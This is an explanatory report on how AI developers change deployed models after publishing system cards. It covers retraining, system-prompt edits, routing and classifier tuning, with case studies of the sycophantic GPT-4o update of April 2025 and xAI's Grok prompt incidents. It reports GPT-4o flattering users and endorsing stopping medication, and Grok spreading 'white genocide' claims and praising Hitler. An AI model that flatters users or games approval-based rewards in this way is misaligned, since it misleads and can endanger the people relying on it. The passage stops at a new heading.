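# Changes to AI models after launch that their safety evaluations do not cover

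## What does a system card cover, and what can change after it is published?

A system card is a report on the safety tests an AI developer ran on a model, usually published on the day the model is released. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all publish such reports. According to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), regulators, researchers and companies that build on the models increasingly treat the published results as evidence of how a system behaves. But developers keep changing their products after launch. They train a model further, rewrite the instructions it receives before every conversation, adjust the filters around it and move users between versions, often under the same product name. The original card stays online, and readers still treat it as the safety record.

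The system card grew out of the model card, a short document stating a trained model's intended use and test results, which researchers proposed in 2019. In 2022, Meta published what it called system cards, including an early one on how Instagram ranks posts. Meta acknowledged that a model card doesn't cover the whole system around a model, according to the essay *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*. OpenAI and Anthropic now use the name for reports on language models. OpenAI opens its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) by describing such a card as "a detailed report of the work we did" to understand and mitigate the model's risks. Google splits this information between two documents. For Gemini 4 Argon, it issued a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report, according to *Gemini 4 Argon*, in the newsletter thezvi.

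### A result belongs to one configuration

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. It covers catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, hacking ability, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts on a computer by itself, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developer intends), the model's own welfare, and general capability. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. They have identical weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model turns a question into an answer. Fable is for the general public and blocks more requests about biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos goes to vetted people and organizations.

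Anthropic chose which setup of the model to examine in each test. For harmful requests, it reports results for two setups. In the first, it sent requests through the API, the connection that other companies' software uses, with no added instructions. In the second, it tested the model as it runs on the public site claude.ai, using a near-final version of the site's system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's messages and that users usually do not see. The model handled harmful requests better with the system prompt. Neither setup included the other safeguards Anthropic runs in production, such as real-time probes. For ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, Anthropic turned off all safeguards.

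OpenAI works in a similar way. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests without system-level safeguards, to make sure that the underlying model met its safety bar, but tested answers to users under 18 with the protections for minors in place. Testing the model without safeguards makes sense because a model that is safe only behind a filter becomes unsafe when the filter fails. But it also means that many of the figures in a system card measure only one part of the system.

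Some settings do not get their own safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers a "pro" setting that uses more computation on each answer. OpenAI did not rerun its safety tests on this setting because it judged the standard setting's results to be strong proxies. It generally did the same for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, but ran separate tests where it thought the setting could change the risk. OpenAI also notes in the GPT-5.5 card that its results come from offline evaluations unless it states otherwise, meaning that it sent the model a fixed set of prepared messages and did not measure answers to live traffic.

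The date of the test also matters. Developers save fixed copies of a model, called snapshots, at various points in its training. Anthropic ran its tests on the final snapshot unless the card states otherwise. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), dated March 2, the company wrote that "we are continually iterating on our models" and that its results apply to the version it shipped on February 26. For comparison, it included scores from the latest versions of older models and warned that these might differ slightly from the scores in earlier cards. Random variation between test runs explains some of that difference, but the phrase "latest versions" suggests that the older models had changed too.

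### One message through a chatbot

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a certain painkiller a six-year-old can take. Several components handle the question before the parent sees an answer, and the developer can change each of them after launch.

Many chatbots run more than one model under a single name and use software to choose a model for each question, which is called routing. At launch, GPT-5 combined a fast model, a slower one that reasons at length, and a router that chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller "mini" models took over. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals such as how often users switch models by hand. The parent's question could therefore go to the reasoning model one month and the fast one the next,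 even though neither model had changed and both were called GPT-5.

The chosen model receives the system prompt before the question. The prompt might include instructions to keep answers short, or to recommend a doctor when a question is about a child's medicine. A developer can edit this text without retraining the model, and the model's name stays the same. OpenAI describes system prompts as easy to modify but more limited in their effect than further training. Still, on claude.ai the system prompt improved Anthropic's results on harmful requests.

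A model computes its answers from its weights. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), today's chatbots don't learn from their conversations as they happen. Developers collect feedback, train a new version and replace the old one with it. Much of this work is post-training. A model first learns to continue passages by training on a vast body of text. Post-training then shapes how it answers, including its tone, what it refuses and how readily it agrees with the user. A developer can post-train a released model again. It can also store the weights at lower numerical precision, called quantization, which makes the model cheaper to run and can change its answers.

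Whether the name reveals new weights depends on the kind of name:

- **A snapshot identifier**, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, refers to one fixed version and should always return that version.
- **An alias** is a name that the developer can point to a newer snapshot while the customer's software goes on requesting the same thing. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat for 19 months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases, as Abraham and Bucknall found.
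- **A family name**, such as "GPT-5" in a chatbot's menu, refers to a product line and fixes no version at all.

Before it answers, the model may search the web, open a file or look up what the parent wrote last week. The retrieved text is added to the question and does not change the model's weights. The developer can add a tool, change the search source or loosen a restriction. For example, once GPT-5 has used a connector (a link to something like the user's email), it can open only stored copies of web pages, so that private data cannot leak through a live request. OpenAI wrote that it might change this arrangement over time, and the model would still be called GPT-5. Web pages also change, so the parent can get a different dose from one week to the next even if the developer does nothing.

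Safety classifiers, another layer, are separate programs that score a request or an answer and can block it. If the developer lowers the score at which a classifier blocks, a question about a child's medicine that went through on Monday may be blocked on Tuesday. OpenAI states in the Astra card that it continues to monitor the tested categories after launch and adjusts safeguards as appropriate. Anthropic gives different names to one set of weights under different safeguards, so the name gives some information about the filters. But Anthropic can retune a classifier without renaming Fable 5.1.

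The answer the parent gets also depends on the product they use. A pharmacy's app that calls the same model through the API may use its own instructions and different filters, and may specify a fixed snapshot where the chatbot does not. According to Abraham and Bucknall, none of the seven developers with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was running.

### Three layers of change

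Abraham and Bucknall sort changes after launch into three layers. The model layer covers changes to the weights, such as another round of post-training. The system layer covers changes to what the developer runs around the weights, such as a stricter safety classifier or new system prompts, tools, retrieval and routing rules. The surface layer covers differences between the places where people use the model. For example, a chatbot and an API can behave differently under the same name.

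A developer can therefore truthfully say that it has not changed the model, even though the answers have changed. This assurance seems especially weak when the change is a new routing rule, which is part of the system layer but can send a user's request to a different set of weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that a test of a frozen model remains valid until the next discrete update, in an essay written mainly to warn about future models that would learn continuously from users. That is right for the weights, but the next update to the product as a whole may be an edit to a paragraph of instructions.

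Abraham and Bucknall use the term silent update for a change that materially affects what users get and that the developer does not publicly tie to a named version and a date. An undisclosed new classifier counts even if the weights stay the same. On a strict reading, a vaguely announced change also counts. If a post says only that the assistant "now feels warmer", outsiders can't tell which version to test or when the old results stopped applying. The definition's weak point is the word "materially", because someone has to decide how large a shift in behavior must be before it matters, and at present that is mostly the developer.

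### Announced, tested, published

The word "silent" refers only to whether the developer disclosed a change. People often confuse three separate questions: whether the developer announced the change, whether it tested the changed system, and whether it published the result. A few invented cases show how the answers can differ.

A company might announce in a dated release note that its assistant now has a friendlier tone, but run no safety tests because it regards tone as a matter of style. Users would be aware of the change, but nobody would know whether it also made the assistant more likely to agree with a user who wants to stop taking prescribed medicine.

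A second company retrains its model, repeats every test in the original card, finds no regression (a worse result than the previous version's) and replaces the old weights without saying anything publicly. This company has been more careful than the first, but outsiders can't tell it apart from a company that ran no tests.

A third announces a new version and says it "passed our safety evaluations", but gives no figures. Readers cannot check which tests were run or how close the results came to failure.

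A fourth developer rewrites its system prompt, then tests the model through the API, where that prompt does not apply. Even if the developer announces the change and publishes all its test results, those results do not measure the effect of the change. A test covers an update only if it includes the part that the developer updated.

A developer that does all three may still do them at different times. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. It published the test results 24 days later, on October 27, in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

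An update card is an addendum of this kind, or any new card for a model that is already on the market. OpenAI now issues them often. It first described GPT-6 Luna in an appendix to the Astra card on September 22. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated October 7, covers updated versions of the two models, which kept their names. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site lists a further addendum for GPT-6 Luna dated October 29. Luna therefore had three safety documents under the same name in 37 days, and readers need to know which version is running to find the right one.

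Edits to a system card do not reliably show whether the model has changed. OpenAI revised the Astra card on September 22, 2026 to correct its scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the original runs. That correction did not require a change to the model. A developer can also change a prompt or a classifier without updating the card.

A card can therefore be accurate about everything the developer tested and still not describe what users now receive. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, attributes this to developers reporting results for a model while users deal with a deployed system of prompts, moderation, hosting, routing and updates. The deployed system may be better for users than the model that was tested. OpenAI estimated that the October 2025 update cut unsatisfactory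 responses to people in distress by 65 to 80 percent, so for those weeks the older figures probably made ChatGPT look worse than it was.

But a reader usually cannot tell whether there is a difference, or in which direction. The GPT-5 card gives results for models OpenAI labels gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, while the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the card that matches one set of names to the other, so an auditor who queries the API cannot determine which snapshot produced the published scores.

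## Why did OpenAI's review pass the GPT-4o update of April 2025?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. It withdrew the update within days because the model was flattering users and agreeing with almost anything they told it. OpenAI had put the update through its normal review, and some of its testers had doubts before launch. OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29 and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, later drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

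Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a model that exploits its raters' quirks so that its answers look better without being better. Praise is the most visible form, but a sycophantic model may also drop a correct answer when a user challenges it, or confirm a mistaken belief about health or money (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said the April update also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

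### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it on Friday. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". Complaints started right away. When one user described a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick, ChatGPT called it genius and suggested investing $30,000, according to VentureBeat (2025). Another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and the model praised their clarity. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reported that the model reassured people who said they had stopped taking their medication. These examples came from users' own posts, so they do not show how often the model responded this way.

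OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday, April 27, that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it edited the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI's first remedy, a new system prompt, was therefore another quick change to the live product. OpenAI mentioned no tests of the new wording. Fortune reported that a user had extracted the old and new prompts, which allowed the public to compare them. According to Georgetown Law, an OpenAI employee also said that the system message used at launch had unintended effects. But the update had changed the weights as well as the prompt, as Lambert (2025) pointed out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, so new instructions could treat only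 part of the problem. After the rollback, Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, told Reddit users that system prompts are too blunt a tool for something as subtle as how a model disagrees.

In less than a week, a ChatGPT user could have received three versions, all called GPT-4o: the new weights with the launch prompt, the new weights with the edited prompt, and the restored older weights.

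### How the training came to favor flattery

OpenAI calls its regular changes to ChatGPT's models "mainline updates". Engineers often test many small adjustments to the training process separately, combine them into one model and then evaluate that model for launch.

Each update involves new post-training. OpenAI first trains a base model to imitate good responses written by people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes responses to prompts, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals are meant to reflect whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. How much OpenAI counts each signal shapes the model's final behavior.

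The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. Lambert considers sycophancy likely when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Someone who asks whether their business plan is good has a stake in the answer, unlike a hired rater.

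A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a new reward signal can change which answers training favors. Suppose the model drafts a frank answer and a flattering answer about a weak business plan. The primary reward signal scores them 8 and 6, and the user-feedback signal scores them 4 and 9. If the primary signal has 80 percent of the weight, the frank answer wins by 7.2 to 6.6. Now suppose that a second change, which also looked harmless when engineers tested it alone, shifts the weights to 60 percent for the primary signal and 40 percent for what users like. The flattering answer then wins by 7.2 to 6.4, and training makes flattery more common, although the primary signal still scores the frank answer higher.

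The update combined several changes, including ones involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

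The published explanations differ in how firmly they name a cause. On April 29, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described user ratings as if they were a routine part of training. Three days later, it described the ratings signal as an addition in this update and said only that several changes "may have played a part". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer internal conclusion, that OpenAI had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. These accounts all point toward user approval, but none includes an experiment that removes one change at a time, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each change contributed.

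### What each stage of the review could detect

OpenAI tested the changes separately, which can miss effects that appear only in combination, but it also reviewed the combined model. That review had four main parts.

OpenAI's offline evaluations covered math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good, including those on behavior. But none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. A model can get better at algebra while becoming more willing to praise a bad plan, and an algebra test would detect only the improvement. OpenAI had research projects on related subjects such as emotional reliance, but it had not made them part of the release process.

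A test for sycophancy was feasible. A researcher identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic developed an evaluation for it in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. By the time VentureBeat covered the rollback, an independent developer, Tim Duffy, had built a public benchmark called syco-bench. One simple method is to ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's opinion attached, and count how often the answer moves toward that opinion.

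The safety evaluations included blocking evaluations, which stop a release if the model fails them. OpenAI aimed these mostly at direct harm by a malicious user. In a sycophantic conversation, the user asks in good faith, gets a pleasing answer and may act on it, so the model has no malicious request to refuse. OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health, which seems closer to the problem. But a model might correctly explain the danger of stopping a medicine and still congratulate a user who says they have stopped taking it.

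OpenAI had some evaluations of deception and of hallucination, in which a model invents facts, but it had used them more to track progress than to stop launches. Only frontier models and risky new products went through certain other checks, including red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behavior.

In the A/B tests, OpenAI gave candidate versions to a small number of users and compared thumbs ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one candidate, which employees came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

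That result was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs ratings and then used thumbs ratings to help judge it. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in both training and the A/B test. The test could show that people liked the answers, but it did not measure whether the answers were good for them.

The fourth part was a hands-on check by experienced model designers, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". It was the only part that picked up a problem. Some testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off.

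OpenAI and the New York Times disagree on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the Times, the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told the reporters that the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be literally true if the discussion never led to a formal objection, but by the Times's account, employees were already calling the problem sycophancy before the launch.

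### Why the warning did not stop the launch

The update had good test scores and users liked it, but a few experts had a bad feeling about it. OpenAI chose to launch it because of the user data, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to trust the user data. The share of people who returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the April update, and HH did well on it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries conclude that performance metrics outweighed the vibe check. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's second account, called this the biggest miss.

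The lack of a sycophancy test explains only part of the failure. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Steven Adler (posting as sjadler, 2025), who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, argued that the company should have tested for sycophancy, but he also asked what the tests would have shown. It is unclear what OpenAI would have done with a bad score. The company already measured deception and hallucination, but the results did not usually block a release. If it had treated sycophancy the same way, it would have weighed a poor result against the user data as one more warning. OpenAI acknowledged that its review of general behavior was less robust and formal than its review of recognized safety risks.

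### What GPT-4o's system card covered

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) is dated August 8, 2024, three months after GPT-4o's release and more than eight months before the April update. More than 100 external red teamers tested snapshots of the model between March and June 2024. The card focuses on catastrophic risks and on risks from the model's new voice features, such as imitating a person's voice or identifying a speaker. OpenAI rated the model medium risk overall because of its score for persuasion.

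The GPT-4o system card does not mention sycophancy. The closest topic it covers is emotional reliance. During early testing, OpenAI noticed users writing as if they had formed a bond with the model, for example "This is our last day together." OpenAI said these cases appeared benign and that it intended to study the subject further. The card calls OpenAI's models "deferential", but only in that users can interrupt them while they are speaking.

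OpenAI did not amend its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) after the April episode. In June 2026, the copy on the company's website still had the original date and no revision note. A second copy, which OpenAI posted on a preprint server in October 2024, has the same date but some different figures. It lists 86 tasks in a test of autonomous abilities by METR, an independent evaluator, while the website copy lists 77. The differences are unrelated to sycophancy, but they mean that a card's date does not always identify a single set of results.

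By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since its launch a year earlier, all focused on personality and helpfulness. OpenAI published system cards for what it called "big new launches", but it did not count these updates as such and described them in release notes instead. Yet it already had a format for adding safety documentation to a released model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), published one month before the sycophantic update, covered a new capability, image generation.

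OpenAI admitted that those notes had too little information about the changes, and that it had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle. Altman told users on X that the personality had improved, but they could not tell from his post that OpenAI had added a reward signal based on their ratings.

A system card for the update might not have prevented the problem. If OpenAI had published the results it had, readers would have seen mostly good scores, and they could have noticed that sycophancy was missing only if they knew to look for it. Describing the new training signal in advance might have been more useful, because it would have given outside researchers a reason to test for flattery.

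### The version that OpenAI restored

On May 2, OpenAI described the restored model as an earlier version with more balanced responses. That version, known internally as GG, was from late March. Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of those updates. OpenAI did not want to restore an older version because GG had brought gains in math, science and coding. The company was still working to add sycophancy tests to its release process when it restored GG.

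The rollback therefore removed the worst version without establishing that its replacement was sound. In an informal check after the rollback, a reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It offered some philosophical senses in which the idea might be worth exploring, then said that no evidence supports any human being a literal deity. We can learn very little from one answer about how a model behaves in a long conversation with someone who wants to be believed.

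Anthropic ran a more systematic check of OpenAI's models that summer. It used a Claude-based agent to produce thousands of simulated interactions, many of them long, and reviewed them by hand and with summaries written by Claude. Anthropic was somewhat concerned about potential harm from misuse and sycophancy in every model it tested except the reasoning model o3. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and the conversations were simulated, but the finding suggests that the problem of sycophancy extended beyond the April release.

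### What OpenAI promised

The April 29 account contained a first set of remedies. OpenAI said that it would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, steer its models away from sycophancy through training and system prompts, let more users test models before release, and offer a choice of default personalities. On May 2 it made more specific promises about its review process:

- It would treat behavior problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
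- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process.
- It would give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision.
- In some cases, it would run an opt-in "alpha" phase to get feedback from interested users before launch.
- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and measure more fully whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce updates to ChatGPT's models whether or not they were subtle, and explain the known limitations of incremental updates.

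The first promise addresses the April decision most directly, because it would let expert testers' misgivings outweigh good user data. But outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI is keeping it, since they don't see the versions that fail internally or the objections the company overrules before a release. The promise to announce updates is easier to check, at least when a change is large enough for users to notice.

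OpenAI did not promise to publish test results for each update or to revise a system card when a model's behavior changed. A list of known limitations is useful, but it could not have included the one that mattered in April, because the company did not know about it. OpenAI later published test results for some updates, including the October 2025 change to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

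Some evidence suggests that behavior improved after May. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two in October and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health issues, although it still missed harmful patterns over long conversations. The commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Turley told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

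### Product defect or safety failure?

Willison, a software developer, called the episode "an AI personality bug" and compared OpenAI's second account to a good report on a service outage. OpenAI filed that account under "Product" on its website. There is a reasonable case for treating the episode as a product fault rather than a safety incident. The fault was unintended, users noticed it almost immediately, and OpenAI could reverse it. Much of the behavior was merely irritating, and the term "safety incident" would stop being useful if it covered every annoying change in tone.

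The update can be considered a safety failure partly because many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, as OpenAI acknowledged. OpenAI also acknowledged that the April behavior raised concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior. Model output that supports a user's decision to stop medication can contribute to physical harm even when no one is trying to misuse the model. The update also conflicted with OpenAI's own rules in the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy.

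Little of the evidence of serious harm concerns the April update specifically. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, and seven other parties filed suits in November, according to PolitiFact. Raine began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, before the update. The HH version was live for only about five days, while the wider set of cases extends through that spring and summer. These cases cannot show what HH did and are more relevant to the versions of GPT-4o before and after it, including the one OpenAI restored. The lawsuits' claims about causation remain allegations.

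On balance, the April launch was a safety failure, even though nobody has shown that this version caused a death or serious injury. In OpenAI's review, the risk of harm by malicious users could block a release, but personality problems in practice did not. The update passed because sycophancy was treated as a personality problem. Calling it a product defect rather than a safety failure relies on the same division that let it pass. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion when it wrote that personality and other behavioral issues should be able to block a launch.

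The quick correction is also weak evidence that users would catch subtler sycophancy. VentureBeat reported that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued that people noticed GPT-4o only because it was very bad at being a sycophant. Users caught the April update because its praise was absurd. A model that agreed with them slightly too often would have been much harder to notice. The GG version stayed in use after the rollback without a comparable outcry.

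### GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it cut off access to earlier models in ChatGPT. Many users found the new model colder, and some had used GPT-4o for companionship or emotional support. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after users protested, and Altman said that removing old models so suddenly had been a mistake.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, as it had announced the month before. The company said that only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users were still choosing it each day (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Some users objected again. According to The Daily Dot's *ChatGPT is retiring some of its models ahead of Valentine’s Day*, one Reddit user posted what they said were new instructions for GPT-4o to present the move to newer models as "positive, safe, and beneficial". Nobody has confirmed that the text was genuine. GPT-4o remained available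 through the API for the time being, so outside developers could still build products with it.

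## What did changes to Grok's instructions do, and what did xAI disclose?

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, traced three public failures of its chatbot, Grok, in 2025 to the instructions it had given the chatbot. In February, Grok ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and in July, it posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler.

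People use Grok in its own apps and on X, Musk's social network, where an account called @grok replies publicly to users who tag it. The May and July failures happened on X, so anyone could read and save the replies.

### How a prompt edit reaches every user

The developer's servers attach the system prompt to every request, so if someone replaces the text, the next reply follows the new version. An edit can reach every user within minutes. New weights take longer because the company has to train them and load copies onto many machines.

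xAI writes its prompts as templates, which combine fixed wording with blanks for software to fill in. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a summary of the collection that xAI later published, lists templates for the chat assistant, the bot on X, a search feature and a tool called Grok Explain. Before each reply, other software has to choose a template, fill in the blanks and send the result to the model. A developer can therefore change Grok's instructions in two ways: by editing a template, or by changing the software that assembles the prompt.

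Companies usually protect live software with code review, in which a second engineer must approve a change before it takes effect. This protects a live prompt only if nobody can edit the prompt without that approval.

### February: sources critical of Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025. Grok had been naming Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X, and within about a week users noticed that these answers had changed. When they asked why, Grok told them it had instructions to ignore "all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", according to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

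Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the instruction existed. He blamed an employee, formerly at OpenAI, who had changed the prompt without asking anyone. He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI "immediately reverted" the change once users pointed it out, as Fortune (2025) reported. He also argued that the system was working as it should, because xAI let users see the prompt. Users did find the edit by reading the prompt, but only after it had gone live.

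Removing the instruction may not have restored the old behavior. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed softer. In tests that April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of them, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI was also using other controls, such as further training. That is possible, but Grok also searches the web and X, so different search results could also have changed its answers. When someone asked for more openness about such controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

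### May: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt for the Grok bot on X. Users who asked about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match or how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service got answers about the alleged persecution of white South Africans. One user who posted a picture of a dog received a long reply about the killing of white farmers. When users objected, Grok apologized and then returned to the subject.

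Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, first documented the pattern, and CNBC and Gizmodo reproduced it. The pattern lasted several hours, according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, and by the next day Grok seemed to be answering normally. The Decoder reported that X appeared to have deleted many of the replies, which left screenshots as the main public evidence.

xAI explained the episode in a statement on X, dated May 16. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* quotes its description of a change that directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic", against xAI's policies and values. xAI said that the person had circumvented its review process. It did not explain how, and it published neither the person's name nor the inserted text. An employee with direct access to the live prompt could have skipped the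 approval step, but xAI has not confirmed that this is what happened.

The only detailed version of the instruction came from Grok's own replies, reported in *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*. They described an order to treat the "white genocide" story as true and to reflect this view "even if the query is unrelated". This description matches what users saw, but language models often make up explanations, and Grok could have inferred the instruction from its own strange replies.

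On May 15, Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, saying that numbers can be manipulated for political reasons. According to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, xAI attributed this answer to the same edit. The Decoder suggested that a general instruction to distrust mainstream narratives might have affected Grok's answers on both subjects. This explanation is less plausible because Grok's answers about South Africa were already back to normal that day.

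xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to prevent employees from editing the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, since its automated systems had missed these.

### July: old instructions return

In early July, Musk announced an update that he said had significantly improved Grok. By July 6, the published prompt included a new instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, on the morning of July 8, that another new instruction was to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased.

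That same day, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without provocation. xAI disabled the bot that evening. On July 9, Musk partly blamed users, saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

xAI gave a different and more detailed explanation late on Friday of that week. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the statement at length. At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated "an upstream code path" for @grok, meaning software that runs before the model receives its input. The update brought back a set of outdated instructions. It was live for 16 hours, which puts the shutdown at about 3 PM on July 8. xAI blamed the system prompt and not the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

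To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the problem disappears, and identified three passages in Grok's instructions. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was an instruction to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the response, and the third was to "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its core values and reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

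This explanation is more specific than OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, but outsiders can't check it because xAI released neither the test results nor the code. Many people had first blamed the published line about politically incorrect claims. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the text xAI blamed and did not find the phrase "not afraid to offend".

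Ian Bicking, a reader of Willison's blog, doubted that a prompt could be the whole cause, since small edits don't push other companies' models into Nazism. He argued that even if the prompt did trigger the behavior, that would show a looser approach to safety at xAI (Willison, 2025). This seems right, because the outdated lines asked for bluntness and a matching tone, and a well-trained model should be able to follow them without praising Hitler. xAI's explanation accounts for why the behavior started on July 7, but not for why the model was so easily pushed into it.

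### How the May remedies performed in July

The July failure came less than two months after xAI promised its remedies, and it got past all of them.

xAI had said it would monitor Grok around the clock. The update went live at 11 PM, xAI says it noticed the bad replies the next morning, and the bot kept posting until the afternoon. heise had described the monitoring team as already in place in May, while Engadget wrote that xAI was still putting it together. If the team was working by July, it either missed the problem overnight or could not shut the bot down quickly.

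The extra review was meant to stop employees from changing the prompt on their own. xAI did not call the July update unauthorized, so the new rule may have worked as designed but not applied to this problem. A reviewer who looks only at edits to prompt files won't see old instructions returning through other software. xAI said it removed the outdated code and rebuilt the whole system to prevent this from happening again.

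Publishing the prompts didn't help either, because the public versions did not include the harmful lines. xAI updated the public collection by hand. Willison called this clearly inadequate and suggested updating the collection automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

### Measuring Grok under successive prompts

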